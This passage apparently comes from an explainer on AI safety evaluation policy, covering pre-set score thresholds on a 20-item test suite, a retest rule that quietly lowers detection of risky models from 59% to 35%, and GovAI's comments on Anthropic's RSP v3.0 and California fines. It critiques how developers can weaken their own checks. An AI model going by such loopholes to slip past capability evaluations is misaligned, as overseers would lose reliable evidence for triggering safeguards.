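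A developer can also set thresholds for a graded score in advance. Before testing the model, it could publish the measure, the number of attempts and the action for each range of scores. On the 20-item suite, a score of 4 might require more frequent tests, a score of 7 a larger test, and a score of 10 the full safeguards. A one-item difference would then usually change the response by at most one step, rather than decide between no action and the full safeguards.

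The rules for repeat tests need to be just as firm. Suppose a developer retests any model that crosses the line at 10, using fresh items, and accepts the second result if it is lower. A model with a true rate of 50% would have to cross twice to trigger safeguards. The chance of that is 35%, so the developer would miss 65% of such models instead of 41%, even though it could present the policy as careful checking.

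Fixing the rules in advance only helps if the company is likely to follow them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place commitments that a company won't honour. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's looser policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Companies may also be more tempted to stay vague because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and it is harder to show that a company broke its promise if it never stated a number.
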